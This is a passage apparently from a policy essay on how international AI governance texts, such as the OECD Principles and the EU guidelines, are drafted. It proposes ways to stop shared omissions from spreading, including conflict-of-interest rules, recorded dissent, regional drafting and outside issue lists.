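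Nobody could repeat this analysis for the OECD Principles or the EU guidelines, because the necessary records are not public. However, members may speak less frankly or settle matters outside meetings if they expect their remarks to be published. Releasing successive drafts and written comments, but not transcripts, would avoid most of this problem and still let researchers trace where a phrase came from.

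Declarations of interests are easier to introduce. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, under which people who helped write a report should avoid approving it on behalf of a government. Before that, the German climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf was a lead author of one report and sat in his country's delegation when governments negotiated its summary. A similar rule at the OECD would have raised questions about Wonki Min, who chaired both the expert group on AI and the committee that approved the Principles. Such a rule separates drafting from approval, but it doesn't reveal assumptions that all the members of an expert group share.

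Recording dissent could address omissions better, because it shows what the majority rejected. The EU group's footnote on long-term risks gave only the sceptics' view. With a short statement from the other side as well, later governments could have seen what the dispute was about and judged it themselves. But governments that want a document everyone can sign have a reason to avoid recorded dissent, because it makes a text harder to present as a consensus. There seems to be no research on whether drafters who borrow from a text pay attention to its dissents.

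### Changing the starting draft

Having regions draft separately would come closest to producing independent texts. If several regions each wrote a draft before combining them, the common version could include issues that only some of them had noticed. World trade rules developed a little like this, as many regional and sectoral agreements came together in the World Trade Organization, but it took decades and nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

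Regional drafting would help less if every region started from the OECD's published text, as Colorado's legislators did with their definition of AI. It also brings back the expense that common drafting was supposed to save, which would be hardest on the states with the fewest specialists. A cheaper version would have each region write a few pages on the problems it wants rules to address before its officials look at any existing template. The common drafters could still write a single text, but they would have several regions' problems to consider. Powerful governments could leave another region's concerns out of the combined text, but they would have to do so knowingly.

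Before seeing a draft, people outside the drafting group, such as labour inspectors, patients' organisations and accident investigators, could also list the issues they thought an AI text should cover. The drafters would then have to answer each item by pointing to the relevant passage, giving a reason for leaving the issue out, or admitting that they had not considered it. Such a list might well have included international labour standards and, by late 2021, general-purpose models.

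No one appears to have tried this systematically on AI governance texts. The closest proposal is a monitoring scheme by Cihon and colleagues, which would use expert surveys and software to find contradictions between organisations' texts, as well as problems that none of them cover. They suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or the board of UN agency heads could review the results. Either would be assessing its own organisations' work, so an independent university or audit office would be a better choice. The reviewers would also need money to follow up, since Day and colleagues find that most UN science advisory bodies have little capacity to track what happens to their advice.

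Different people would need to replace the list regularly. If every government used the same list, drafters might stop looking for anything not on it, and its gaps would spread as a template's do.
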